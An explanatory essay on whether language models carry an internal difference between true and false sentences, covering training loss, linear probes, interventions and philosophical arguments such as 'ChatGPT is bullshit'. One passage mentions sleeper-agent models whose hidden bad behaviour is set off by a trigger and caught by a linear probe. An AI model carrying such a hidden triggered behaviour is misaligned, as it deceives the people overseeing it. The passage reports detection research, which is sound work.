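# Whether language models carry an internal difference between true and false sentences

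## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Some of its sentences are false, and these usually read as smoothly as the true ones. Some writers hold that because training rewards a model only for predicting text, what happens inside it doesn't differ systematically between true and false sentences.

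If language models carry no internal difference between true and false sentences, nobody can build a detector that flags a model's false sentences by looking inside it. Checking them would always require an outside source, such as a search engine, a database or a person who knows the answer. If models do carry such a difference, even if only in some cases, developers could use the model's internal numbers to flag some of its false sentences.

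The claim is hard to test, mostly because people use the same words for several different claims. Distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how training works.

### What training rewards

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each fragment with an identifying number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next-token objective is to give high probability to the token that actually comes next, across a huge body of text that developers take mainly from the web. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token in the document is the right answer.

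The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a passage of $T$ tokens, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is zero when $p = 1$, one bit when $p = 1/2$, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

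Suppose a corpus contains the words "The capital of Australia is" many times over, followed by Canberra in 80% of cases and by Sydney in the other 20%. Treat each city as one token, and suppose that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. A model that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss on that word of

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

and no other prediction does better. Even odds cost 1 bit. A model that gives Canberra 0.95, and so leans harder towards the truth than the corpus does, pays about 0.92 bits. Now swap the percentages, so that Sydney follows 80% of the time. The best achievable loss is 0.72 bits again, with the wrong city in front. The calculation depends on how often people wrote each word, and which city is in fact the capital appears nowhere in it.

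The model's layers sit between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token starts as a list of numbers and every layer adds to those numbers. Part of the addition comes from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and part comes from a computation on the token's own list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the list at any layer as a running sum of the starting list and everything the layers have added so far. The list at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to compute a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary of four words, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5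 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The loss depends only on those final probabilities and does not specify what the intermediate hidden states contain. Most of the dispute is about the contents of those states.

A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of post-training. Instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to example instructions paired with correct responses, and preference alignment trains the model on pairs of continuations that people have marked as accepted or rejected. Post-training can favour correctness indirectly, when the example answers are mostly right or the raters reject errors, or directly, when a developer rewards only the right solution to a maths problem. So the argument from the training objective applies most clearly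 to base models.

The word "gradient" can also cause confusion because it has two senses. In training, the gradient is a derivative that gives the rate at which the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model changed slightly. Training nudges every number in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient can also be a graded difference inside the finished model, a quantity that is higher for true sentences and lower for false ones. Someone who says that a model has "no gradient between true and false" may mean either. The derivative makes no reference to truth, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the finished model has no graded difference. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a broader version of this inference, that a simple training objective implies unsophisticated internal processing, and call it a misconception, though philosophers have offered other arguments for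 the claim.

### Four readings of the claim

The claim splits into four.

- The loss reading: the training loss has no term for truth.
- The statement reading: no internal state varies with statement truth, meaning whether a sentence that someone gives the model to read is true.
- The answer reading: no internal state varies with answer correctness, meaning whether an answer that the model itself produces is right.
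- The use reading: the model does not use any such state when it produces its output.

A critic could refute the loss reading only by finding a term in the training objective whose value depends on truth. The next-token objective has no such term, so the loss reading is correct for base models, and showing this doesn't require an experiment.

It also settles much less than it seems to. The Australia example assumed that the surrounding text gave no help, but real text often does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a toy corpus in which each text assigns attributes to two subjects, and a hidden coin flip makes either both attributes correct or both random. If half the texts are truthful and there are ten possible attributes, a model that ignores the coin does best by giving the second subject's correct attribute a probability of 0.55. A model with access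 to the coin can give it a probability of 1 in every truthful text. The ordinary loss therefore falls when the model distinguishes truthful texts from random ones, so the loss reading could be true even if the statement reading is false.

Hidden states that separate true sentences from false ones would refute the statement reading, provided they do so on sentences and topics that the experimenters did not use to find the difference. This condition is needed because almost any two different sentences produce different hidden states. If the true sentences in a test set happened to be shorter, or to name better-known cities, the states would separate for reasons unrelated to truth. Plausibility is a subtler rival explanation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes, though they generalise well to other datasets, may track coherence or likelihood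 instead of belief. True sentences are often also the more likely ones, so a convincing test needs sentences whose truth and likelihood do not match, such as popular misconceptions.

The answer reading concerns the model's own output. Evidence against it would be a score, computed from hidden states, that ranks the model's right answers above its wrong ones on new questions. (The model's output probabilities might also do this if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right.) *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies input statements and treats research on the correctness of outputs as a separate line of work. The two are worth keeping separate because a model might cleanly distinguish "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" when reading them, yet have no internal sign of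 error when it answers a question whose answer it never learned. Or it might have a state that registers only how obscure a question is. Such a state would predict wrong answers fairly well, but it would be identical for a true and a false sentence on the same subject. A model may also encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one, as *Not One Belief* (2026) reports from earlier work by Orgad and colleagues.

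A detector for a model's own falsehoods can work only if the answer reading is false. Many of the best-known experiments concern the statement reading instead, and success in those experiments does not automatically carry over.

Evidence against the use reading has to be causal. It must show that changing the state changes the model's answers in the way that the state's supposed meaning predicts. Such a result would also refute the statement reading or the answer reading, since a model cannot use a state that does not exist. Refuting either of those would not refute the use reading, because a model could carry a clear internal difference between true and false without using it to produce any of its answers.

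### How a probe works

Researchers usually test the statement and answer readings with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to see what each layer of a neural network contributes.

The experiment by Poulis and colleagues is a fairly typical application to truth. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each sentence through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 32 layers, and saved the hidden state at the closing full stop, because by that position the model has taken in the whole sentence. Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each layer they subtracted the average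 hidden state and then fitted a list of weights $w$ in the formula

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state after the subtraction and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only $w$, and the language model stays exactly as it was. The fitted $w$ is the truth direction at that layer: the further a hidden state lies along it, the more confidently the probe labels the sentence true.

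They fitted the weights on 1,116 of the sentences and tested them on the other 478. Separate test sentences are essential because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally sort 1,116 training sentences perfectly even if their labels are random, so a good score on the training sentences is not evidence of an internal difference between true and false ones.

Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not remove every worry. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a standard critique of the method, reports that probes can extract a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights, so such a network is a better baseline than chance. Another check is to fit the same probe to random labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. Belinkov notes that this check suits properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to properties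 of whole sentences, such as truth.

Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off between "true" and "false", but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of truth.

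An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks the sentences almost perfectly backwards, so something in the hidden states still separates the true ones from the false ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that a below-chance readout does not by itself show that the truth was lost. Even a score at chance is only weak evidence that a model doesn't encode truth. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing, and Poulis and colleagues grant that a model might encode truth nonlinearly or spread it across the network, where their probes would miss it.

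The statement and answer readings deny that any state of a certain kind exists, so one well-controlled probe that finds such a state refutes them for the model and sentences tested. A failed probe rules out only one sort of state in one place, though a long run of careful failures would still be some evidence for these readings.

### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses this information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction well established. Experimenters fit the probe after the model is trained, using labels they supply themselves, so the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe found.

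Past results differ on whether a model uses the properties that probes find in its hidden states, so use has to be checked for each property. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's hidden states. Properties that were easy to probe did not necessarily matter much to the model's word predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement.

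This may not matter for a detector. Barez and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. A simple linear detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, which it could do whether or not the direction it read helped cause the behaviour.

Testing the use reading takes an intervention: changing a hidden state during a run to see whether the output changes. One kind deletes a direction. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the experimenter replaces each hidden state $h$ with

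$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for the rest of the model to read. Another kind, activation patching, copies the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction from one run into another, say from a true sentence into a false one. A third, steering, adds a multiple of the direction and checks whether the model's verdict on a false sentence moves from "no" towards "yes".

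Interventions can also give misleading results. Deletion may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Steering may change the answers by altering several features at once, or by working through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Steering is stronger evidence when a change of the same size in an unrelated direction does not affect the answers.

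## The case that nothing in a model marks false sentences

People who think models carry no internal difference between true and false sentences mostly argue from how models are built rather than from failed probes. In an early version of the argument, Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings word forms together by how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Murray Shanahan made a similar argument about truth in 2022. He wrote that a model only estimates which words are likely to follow which others, so its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) quote both passages in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* before arguing against them.

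Shanahan's sentence is close to the statement reading, but he was referring only to the bare model, and he did not deny that a model contains information. In his view, it contains knowledge the way an encyclopedia does, and saying that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) complained that readers took his earlier paper to be reductionist. He now thinks he should have written that many intelligent tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it.

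There are three separate arguments for the claim, one from the training objective, one from the mechanism that true and false outputs share, and one from what models can represent.

### The argument from the objective

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, gave the best-known version in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They borrow the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar keeps the truth in view in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't bother with it. Turned into an argument for the claim, their reasoning runs like this:

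1. Developers build a language model to produce likely text.
2. Likely text is not the same thing as true text.
3. So the model is indifferent to truth.
4. So nothing inside the model varies with whether a sentence is true.

Hicks and colleagues argue for line 3 without settling whether a chatbot has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they presumably match what its developers designed it to do, which is to write like a person. Either way, it isn't trying to convey truths, and Hicks and colleagues call the result "soft" bullshit. They argue more tentatively that a chatbot may also produce "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do.

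They concede that true sentences may be more likely than false ones. If people are right more often than chance, text that resembles theirs will be too. In their view the model is still indifferent to truth, since good human bullshit also contains some truth, which helps make it convincing. They write that when a model tracks the truth, it does so indirectly and incidentally.

This concession leaves line 4 without support. "Indifferent to truth" can mean that a system doesn't aim to tell the truth, or that nothing in the system changes when the truth does. Hicks and colleagues argue for the first, but line 4 requires the second. A thermometer has no aims, yet its mercury rises with the temperature. Moreover, if a system without intentions is automatically indifferent, no measurement of its hidden states could show that its output isn't soft bullshit. Their conclusion therefore can't predict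 what such a measurement would find.

Levinstein and Herrmann find the same mistake in Bender's and Shanahan's arguments. In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the mistake as inferring how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. A system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Their example is evolution, which selects for passing on genes, not for truth, yet produced people who track the truth in at least some domains some of the time.

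The inference also fails for other properties. The cross-entropy loss has no term for whether a noun is plural or where the pieces stand in the board game Othello, but researchers have decoded both from the internal states of language models, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. A model's internal states can therefore vary with a property that has no term in the loss.

A defender can repair the argument by adding the premise that tracking truth would not help a model predict text. Tracking plurals clearly helps, because a plural noun changes the verb that follows, but the benefit of tracking truth is less obvious. The comparison with evolution is also weakest here, since an animal that misjudges a cliff edge may die, while training penalizes a base model only for misjudging what people write, and people write many false things. Levinstein and Herrmann expect truth to be useful for prediction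 in many contexts, but they regard the existence of beliefs in language models as largely an empirical question. That seems right to the extent that settling the repaired argument requires finding out what helps to predict real text, which can't be done by reading the formula for the loss.

Even with the repair, the argument covers only base models, since post-training can reward correctness. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point about a similar argument, meant to show that language models lack beliefs. A defender can answer that the people who rate a model's outputs in post-training reward what they like. Herrmann and Levinstein, who oppose the argument, also describe this training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. How far post-training favours truth therefore depends on the raters, and line 1 no longer accurately describes the model after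 post-training.

### The dispute over "bullshit"

Most published replies to Hicks and colleagues concern whether "bullshit" is the right word, and only some bear on hidden states. Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) agree that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but want to define it by flaws in the output, such as falsity or pseudo-profundity, instead of by the process behind it. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*, a talk that develops their proposal. One is that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Another is that comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because the human could care about the truth and doesn't, whereas it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything.

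Their remaining reason is that Hicks and colleagues' account counts everything a chatbot writes as bullshit. Wyatt illustrates the problem with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude writes a mock referee's report that identifies real flaws in a draft. People would naturally call the list bullshit and the report helpful. Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit, and they accept this because they hold that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it gets things right.

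Only the point about fine-tuning counts against the claim about internal states, and it concerns the model's outputs. Defining bullshit in terms of flawed output doesn't settle what happens inside the model. Wyatt also grants that a more sophisticated account of the process might answer both the point about fine-tuning and the one about the two cases.

Wyatt also describes Florian Cova's example of bullshit that tracks the truth. A waiter in a pompous restaurant tells a tourist that a dish is the "Prince of the Seas" in a sauce of Provençal fruits, and the tourist receives sardines in oil. The description is bullshit, but an experienced diner could guess from it what the dish contains. If Cova is right, someone could accept that models produce bullshit and still expect to find an internal difference between true and false sentences.

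Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, denies both that ChatGPT produces bullshit and that it is indifferent to truth. He argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter pursues some other motive at the expense of truth, and a chatbot has no such motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines, and nobody calls that bullshit. A shorter reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Hicks and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They admit that a rock can't care about truth either and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. But they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions, and that its designers and users have aims even if it has none.

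Discussing indifference to truth, Routledge compares a model to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, which helps a walker find geographic north. Likewise, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He adds that how well this works depends on the quality of the training data and fine-tuning.

Routledge's compass comparison is a good one, partly because of its limits. A compass points to magnetic north rather than geographic north, and near the poles the difference can be large. A model's hidden states might likewise follow what people usually write, which matches the truth about *Romeo and Juliet* but not about popular misconceptions. Hicks and colleagues could accept everything Routledge says about the compass and reply that this is what they meant by tracking the truth incidentally. The two sides would then agree about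 how the model works and disagree about whether to call it "indifferent". Neither has shown whether a model's hidden states follow truth itself or only how often a phrase appears.

### The argument from a shared mechanism

Hicks and colleagues have a further complaint, this time against the word "hallucination", and it suggests a different argument for the claim. When a person hallucinates, on some philosophical accounts, something unusual happens that does not happen in ordinary perception. When a chatbot writes a falsehood, nothing unusual happens. The same process produced its true sentences. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on why models hallucinate, makes a similar point: people observe that an output is false, but the model has no separate module for beliefs or justification that worked in one case and failed in the other. As premises and a conclusion:

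1. A model produces its right and wrong answers by the same computation.
2. People attach the label "hallucination" afterwards, by comparing the answers with the world.
3. So no internal state differs between the right answers and the wrong ones.

The first premise is true in an important sense. Once training has ended, the model's adjustable numbers stay fixed. Write them as $\theta$. For any input $x$, the hidden state is

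$$h = f_\theta(x),$$

with the same $f$ and the same $\theta$ every time. But the answer reading concerns $h$, and $h$ changes whenever the input changes it. Having one mechanism doesn't mean having one state.

A pocket calculator can contain a sign of its own errors even if no part of it is designed to detect them. Suppose it works out each product in full and then drops every digit after the eighth. For 1,234 × 5,678 it displays 7,006,652, which is exact. For 12,345 × 67,891 the product is 838,114,395, and the calculator drops the final 5, so its answer is slightly wrong. The same circuits produce both answers, but anyone who could read the discarded digits could identify the inexact answers, because at least one of their discarded digits isn't zero.

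A stopped clock, by contrast, is right twice a day, but nothing in the clock is different at those two moments. Both devices satisfy the two premises, since each has one mechanism and people judge its output afterwards. Yet the clock has no internal mark of error and the other device does, so the premises don't settle which of them a language model resembles.

The second premise supports the conclusion even less, because whether things differ does not depend on who labels them or when. Blood samples already differed before doctors examined them and named the blood groups.

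The argument does rule out one kind of detector, which would have to predict the outcome of a random draw. The model in the Australia example gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. Chatbots usually choose the next token by a weighted random draw, so this one will write Sydney in about one run in five. The hidden states before the draw are the same in every run, so no probe on them could tell which runs will end in error. Other detectors remain possible. After the draw, the chosen city becomes part of the model's input, and the hidden states can then differ between runs. A probe might also distinguish this question from one on which the model gives a single answer nearly all the probability. According to *Language Without Propositions*, the draw is not responsible for most falsehoods. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and models still produce falsehoods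 when the randomness is removed.

A defender might instead argue that truth depends on the world. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would become false without any change to any existing model, so no internal state can guarantee that a sentence is true. This is correct, and it applies equally to human brains. But on the answer reading, the states behind right answers do not even tend to differ from those behind wrong ones. The argument doesn't support this stronger claim, because such a tendency can exist even though a change in the world could make a right answer wrong.

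### The argument from representation

*Language Without Propositions* rests its main case on a claim about what models can represent, starting from a remark the psychologist Steven Pinker made in conversation with Richard Dawkins. Pinker said that models hallucinate for a systematic reason, because there is "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as that Paris is the capital of France. In his account, a model has blends of things that tend to occur together in its training data, so its output is always plausible but only sometimes factual.

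*Language Without Propositions* develops this by distinguishing two problems. The *truth source problem* is that nobody supplies models with truths reliably marked as such. Training text contains errors, users can be mistaken or dishonest, and web searches return unreliable pages. Some falsehoods also appear more often than the corresponding truths. The paper cites evidence that the myth that people use 10% of their brains is more common in print than its correction, and that older corpora called Pluto the ninth planet more often than a dwarf planet.

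The *truth representation problem* is that models have no internal representation of propositions, the things that are true or false. The paper treats the problems as independent. A model trained only on truths might still recombine them into falsehoods, and a model with a perfect format for storing truths would gain nothing if nobody gave it any. The falsehoods that most interest the paper are those that appear nowhere in the training data, and it attributes them to the truth representation problem. The argument has this form:

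1. Propositions are what is true or false, so a system that represents truth must represent propositions.
2. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no units for propositions.
3. So language models do not represent truth, and truth cannot constrain what they write.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as a unit for a proposition. The paper defines one as a discrete representation that can be recombined with others and meets three conditions. First, it has a definite value, which may be true, false or a probability. Second, it can be found and changed separately. Third, the training, the architecture or an added body of knowledge ties it to a checkable fact or to a reliable stand-in, such as a curated database.

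Evidence from model editing suggests that current models fail the condition about independent change. De Cao and colleagues edited a model that had completed "The capital of Namibia is" with "Namibia" so that it produced "Windhoek" instead. The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. They attribute this to the model having no dedicated place for a single fact, so that changing one fact reshapes a whole region of the space where it stores others.

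Suppose that this is all correct. The conclusion still goes further than the premises, because a hidden state can vary with truth without containing a separately editable unit for each proposition. A single truth direction shared by thousands of sentences would fail the paper's definition and still refute the statement reading. (It isn't obvious that human beliefs pass the test of independent change either, since people who revise one belief often revise others with it.)

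Premise 2 is also too simple. Attention lets the hidden state at the last word include information from the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a judgement about the sentence could therefore be stored there. Experiments are needed to show whether one is.

*Language Without Propositions* acknowledges that probing studies have found directions in hidden states associated with factual content. It also says that models represent atomic propositions, meaning those whose truth is independent of one another, but spread each one over a great many vectors. The paper objects to this format and proposes that future models give each atomic proposition something like a vector of its own, so that engineers could change one without disturbing the rest. It therefore describes propositions as spread out and tangled, but the statement reading would be supported only if they were absent.

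### The quarrel with Chalmers

The paper argues mainly against the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2025 proposed explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing them or treating them as probable. Chalmers considers the objection that models have no beliefs because developers train them only to predict the next word. He replies that later training often rewards true answers, and that even without it, the best possible prediction may require generally true beliefs about the world.

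*Language Without Propositions* answers that "best" is ambiguous. If it means statistically best, a model needs no beliefs, and its accuracy is an unreliable by-product. If it means most truthful, that goal sometimes conflicts with the statistical one, because some true statements are less common than their false alternatives, as with the myth about brain use.

That is a fair objection to the view that good prediction and truthfulness always coincide, but it doesn't rule out Chalmers's suggestion that true beliefs might be a means to good prediction. A model could predict best by writing the myth in one context and the correction in another, and a state that distinguishes the two might help it do both. A by-product can also be reliable enough to detect, as smoke from a fire is.

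The paper also objects to Chalmers's idea that a model's middle layers hold propositions. It describes those layers as the product of post-training and editing techniques, which would make them a later addition to the model's basic vocabulary of tokens. This is wrong, because next-token training adjusts the numbers in every layer, so a base model has working middle layers before any post-training begins. The error undermines the suggestion that middle-layer knowledge is a kind of patch, but it doesn't affect the evidence that edits to one fact spill over to others.

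The last disagreement is about error rates. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter can attribute beliefs to a speaker only if most of what the speaker believes is true and consistent. *Language Without Propositions* argues that models are wrong too often to meet this standard. Chalmers points out that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many topics. The paper responds that people who make mistakes still have other beliefs they can use to justify what they say, whereas a model produces everything by one statistical mechanism. Here the argument from representation depends on the argument from a shared mechanism, so it has the same gap.

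### What would count against each argument

If the argument from the objective works as Hicks and colleagues state it, it supports the loss reading, which nobody disputes for base models. With the added premise that truth doesn't help prediction, it would also support the statement reading and probably the answer reading. If probes on a base model separated true sentences from false ones even for popular misconceptions, that would refute both this repaired version and Shanahan's sentence from 2022. Hicks and colleagues are not committed to line 4, so they could accept such a finding and still call the output bullshit.

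The shared-mechanism argument compares a model's right answers with its wrong ones, so it would support the answer reading. Its defenders should give it up if a probe can identify a model's wrong answers from more than how obscure the questions are.

The argument from representation aims mainly at the use reading, because its conclusion is that truth cannot constrain what a model writes. Its stronger interpretation, that models represent no truth at all, would also support the statement reading. A successful, well-controlled steering experiment would be evidence against the argument, because it would mean that something that varies with truth can constrain the output. It would not refute the narrower thesis that no proposition has a unit of its own. Refuting that thesis would take a method of changing one stored fact without changing unrelated ones.

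Sceptics are right to ask for more evidence than a high probe score, and their critics agree. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose own probes generalised poorly, list properties that a probe might mistake for truth, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They also imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast well by reversing his uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. A probe might extract truth from a model in the same indirect way.

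To exclude such cases, they adopt three conditions from Harding (2023). A state represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent, meaning that it can mark a false sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A state can meet these to different degrees, and both authors are open to the possibility that no state in a language model meets them well enough to count as a belief. The claim that nothing marks false sentences is stronger than the claim that no state is a belief, because a state could fall well short of a belief and still take higher values for true sentences than for false ones.

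## The case that predicting text rewards tracking truth

The argument from the training objective assumes that tracking truth would not help a model predict text. Its main opponents argue that it would help, because people who write one false thing tend to write others, so a model that can tell accurate text from inaccurate text will better predict the rest of a document. Tracking truth lowers the loss only because true and false sentences tend to appear in different documents.

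### Guessing who is writing

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of this idea called the persona hypothesis. Web text comes from many sources, such as a health agency that writes that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, and a conspiracy site that writes that contaminants in the shots cause cancer. No source is right about everything, but the more reliable ones resemble one another, perhaps in how formally they write or in which facts they accept. The paper calls such a cluster of sources a persona. A model can infer an author's persona from the first half of a page and use it to predict the second half, even if it has seen nothing by that author on the topic.

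The hypothesis covers only falsehoods that people write. Joshi and colleagues set aside those that models make up, which are the kind that *Language Without Propositions* focuses on most.

Joshi and colleagues draw some of their evidence from Alpaca, a model post-trained to follow instructions. They trained it further on true answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark full of popular misconceptions, and then tested it on the rest. The share of its answers rated truthful rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10% according to the automatic judge and 7% according to the human judges. The questions concern unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality wouldn't help the model answer a question about weather and climate. A similar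 amount of training on ordinary trivia questions did not make the model more truthful. Joshi and colleagues infer that Alpaca already had a truthful persona and that the training made it use that persona more often.

Joshi and colleagues mention a simpler explanation in a footnote. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to say "no" more often. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still cut it to 31%. They also fitted a linear probe that predicted, from the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe did better than guessing, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall. They think it probably detected the question's style or a false assumption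 in it, neither of which is the truth of a statement.

Their artificial experiment bears more directly on the training objective. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems, each labelled with the name of the agent that produced it. Every operator had two meanings, and they picked one at random to count as true. If the true meaning was addition and the false one was subtraction, the true answer to "3 op 2" was 5 and the false answer was 1. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time.

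When agents behaved consistently across operators, a probe fitted on half the operators could predict whether the network's answer would be truthful on the other half. The network also generalised a truthful agent's behaviour to an operator it had never seen that agent use. In another corpus, each agent was truthful on a different handful of operators, so the agents did not form a truthful cluster. Probes then did worse and varied more from run to run, and on the new operator the network favoured the false answer for the agent that had been most truthful in training. Both corpora contained true statements about every operator, but grouping those statements could help the network predict the text only in the first.

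Just before the network wrote an answer, probes of its hidden state recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, far more often than they recovered the answer to an unrelated operation. This held whether or not the agent was truthful. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the agent.

### True statements in company

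A persona may be based only on style. If formal prose is true more often, a model could predict text well by tracking formality, and a probe that seemed to detect truth would actually be detecting formality. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues rule this out by design in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, the paper with the hidden coin flip. They start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that in ordinary text, true statements appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, more often than by chance. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

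They checked the hypothesis on a collection of articles in which annotators had marked every mention of an event as having happened, not having happened, or uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain cases, 2.09% of about 71,000 mentions were false. If falsehoods were distributed at random, the probability that two mentions were both false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. For two mentions in the same article, the actual figure was 0.0009, roughly double.

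This is weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told the annotators of *MAVEN-FACT* to judge each event from the text alone, so "certainly false" means that the article says the event did not happen. A sentence like "Police made no arrests, and nobody claimed responsibility" could be entirely true and still supply two certainly false events, while an article that confidently described an invented battle would supply a certainly true one. The figures show that denials cluster, but they don't measure how strong the effect is for false claims. The hypothesis is still plausible, since few people would expect an encyclopedia and a conspiracy site to have the same error rate.

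### What the hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues work out how much a model gains by tracking truth if the hypothesis holds. They use texts of four tokens, $x\ y\ x'\ y'$, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. The coin flip is a hidden bit $T$ that determines whether the text is truthful. With probability $\rho$ it is, so $y = g(x)$ and $y' = g(x')$. Otherwise, both attributes are random draws from a list of $A$ attributes.

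Consider the prediction of the last token, $y'$, by a model that has memorised every correct attribute but ignores $T$. It does best by giving the correct attribute a probability $p$ and each wrong one a probability $q$, where

$$p = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{A}, \qquad q = \frac{1-\rho}{A}.$$

Its average loss is then

$$L_{\text{without } T} = -p\log_2 p - (A-1)\,q\log_2 q .$$

A model that has $T$ pays nothing in truthful texts, where it can be certain, and $\log_2 A$ bits in random ones, where nobody can do better than an even guess. Its average loss is

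$$L_{\text{with } T} = (1-\rho)\log_2 A .$$

As the list of attributes grows, the difference between the two approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho$. Both models pay for guessing random attributes. The one that ignores $T$ pays for the coin as well.

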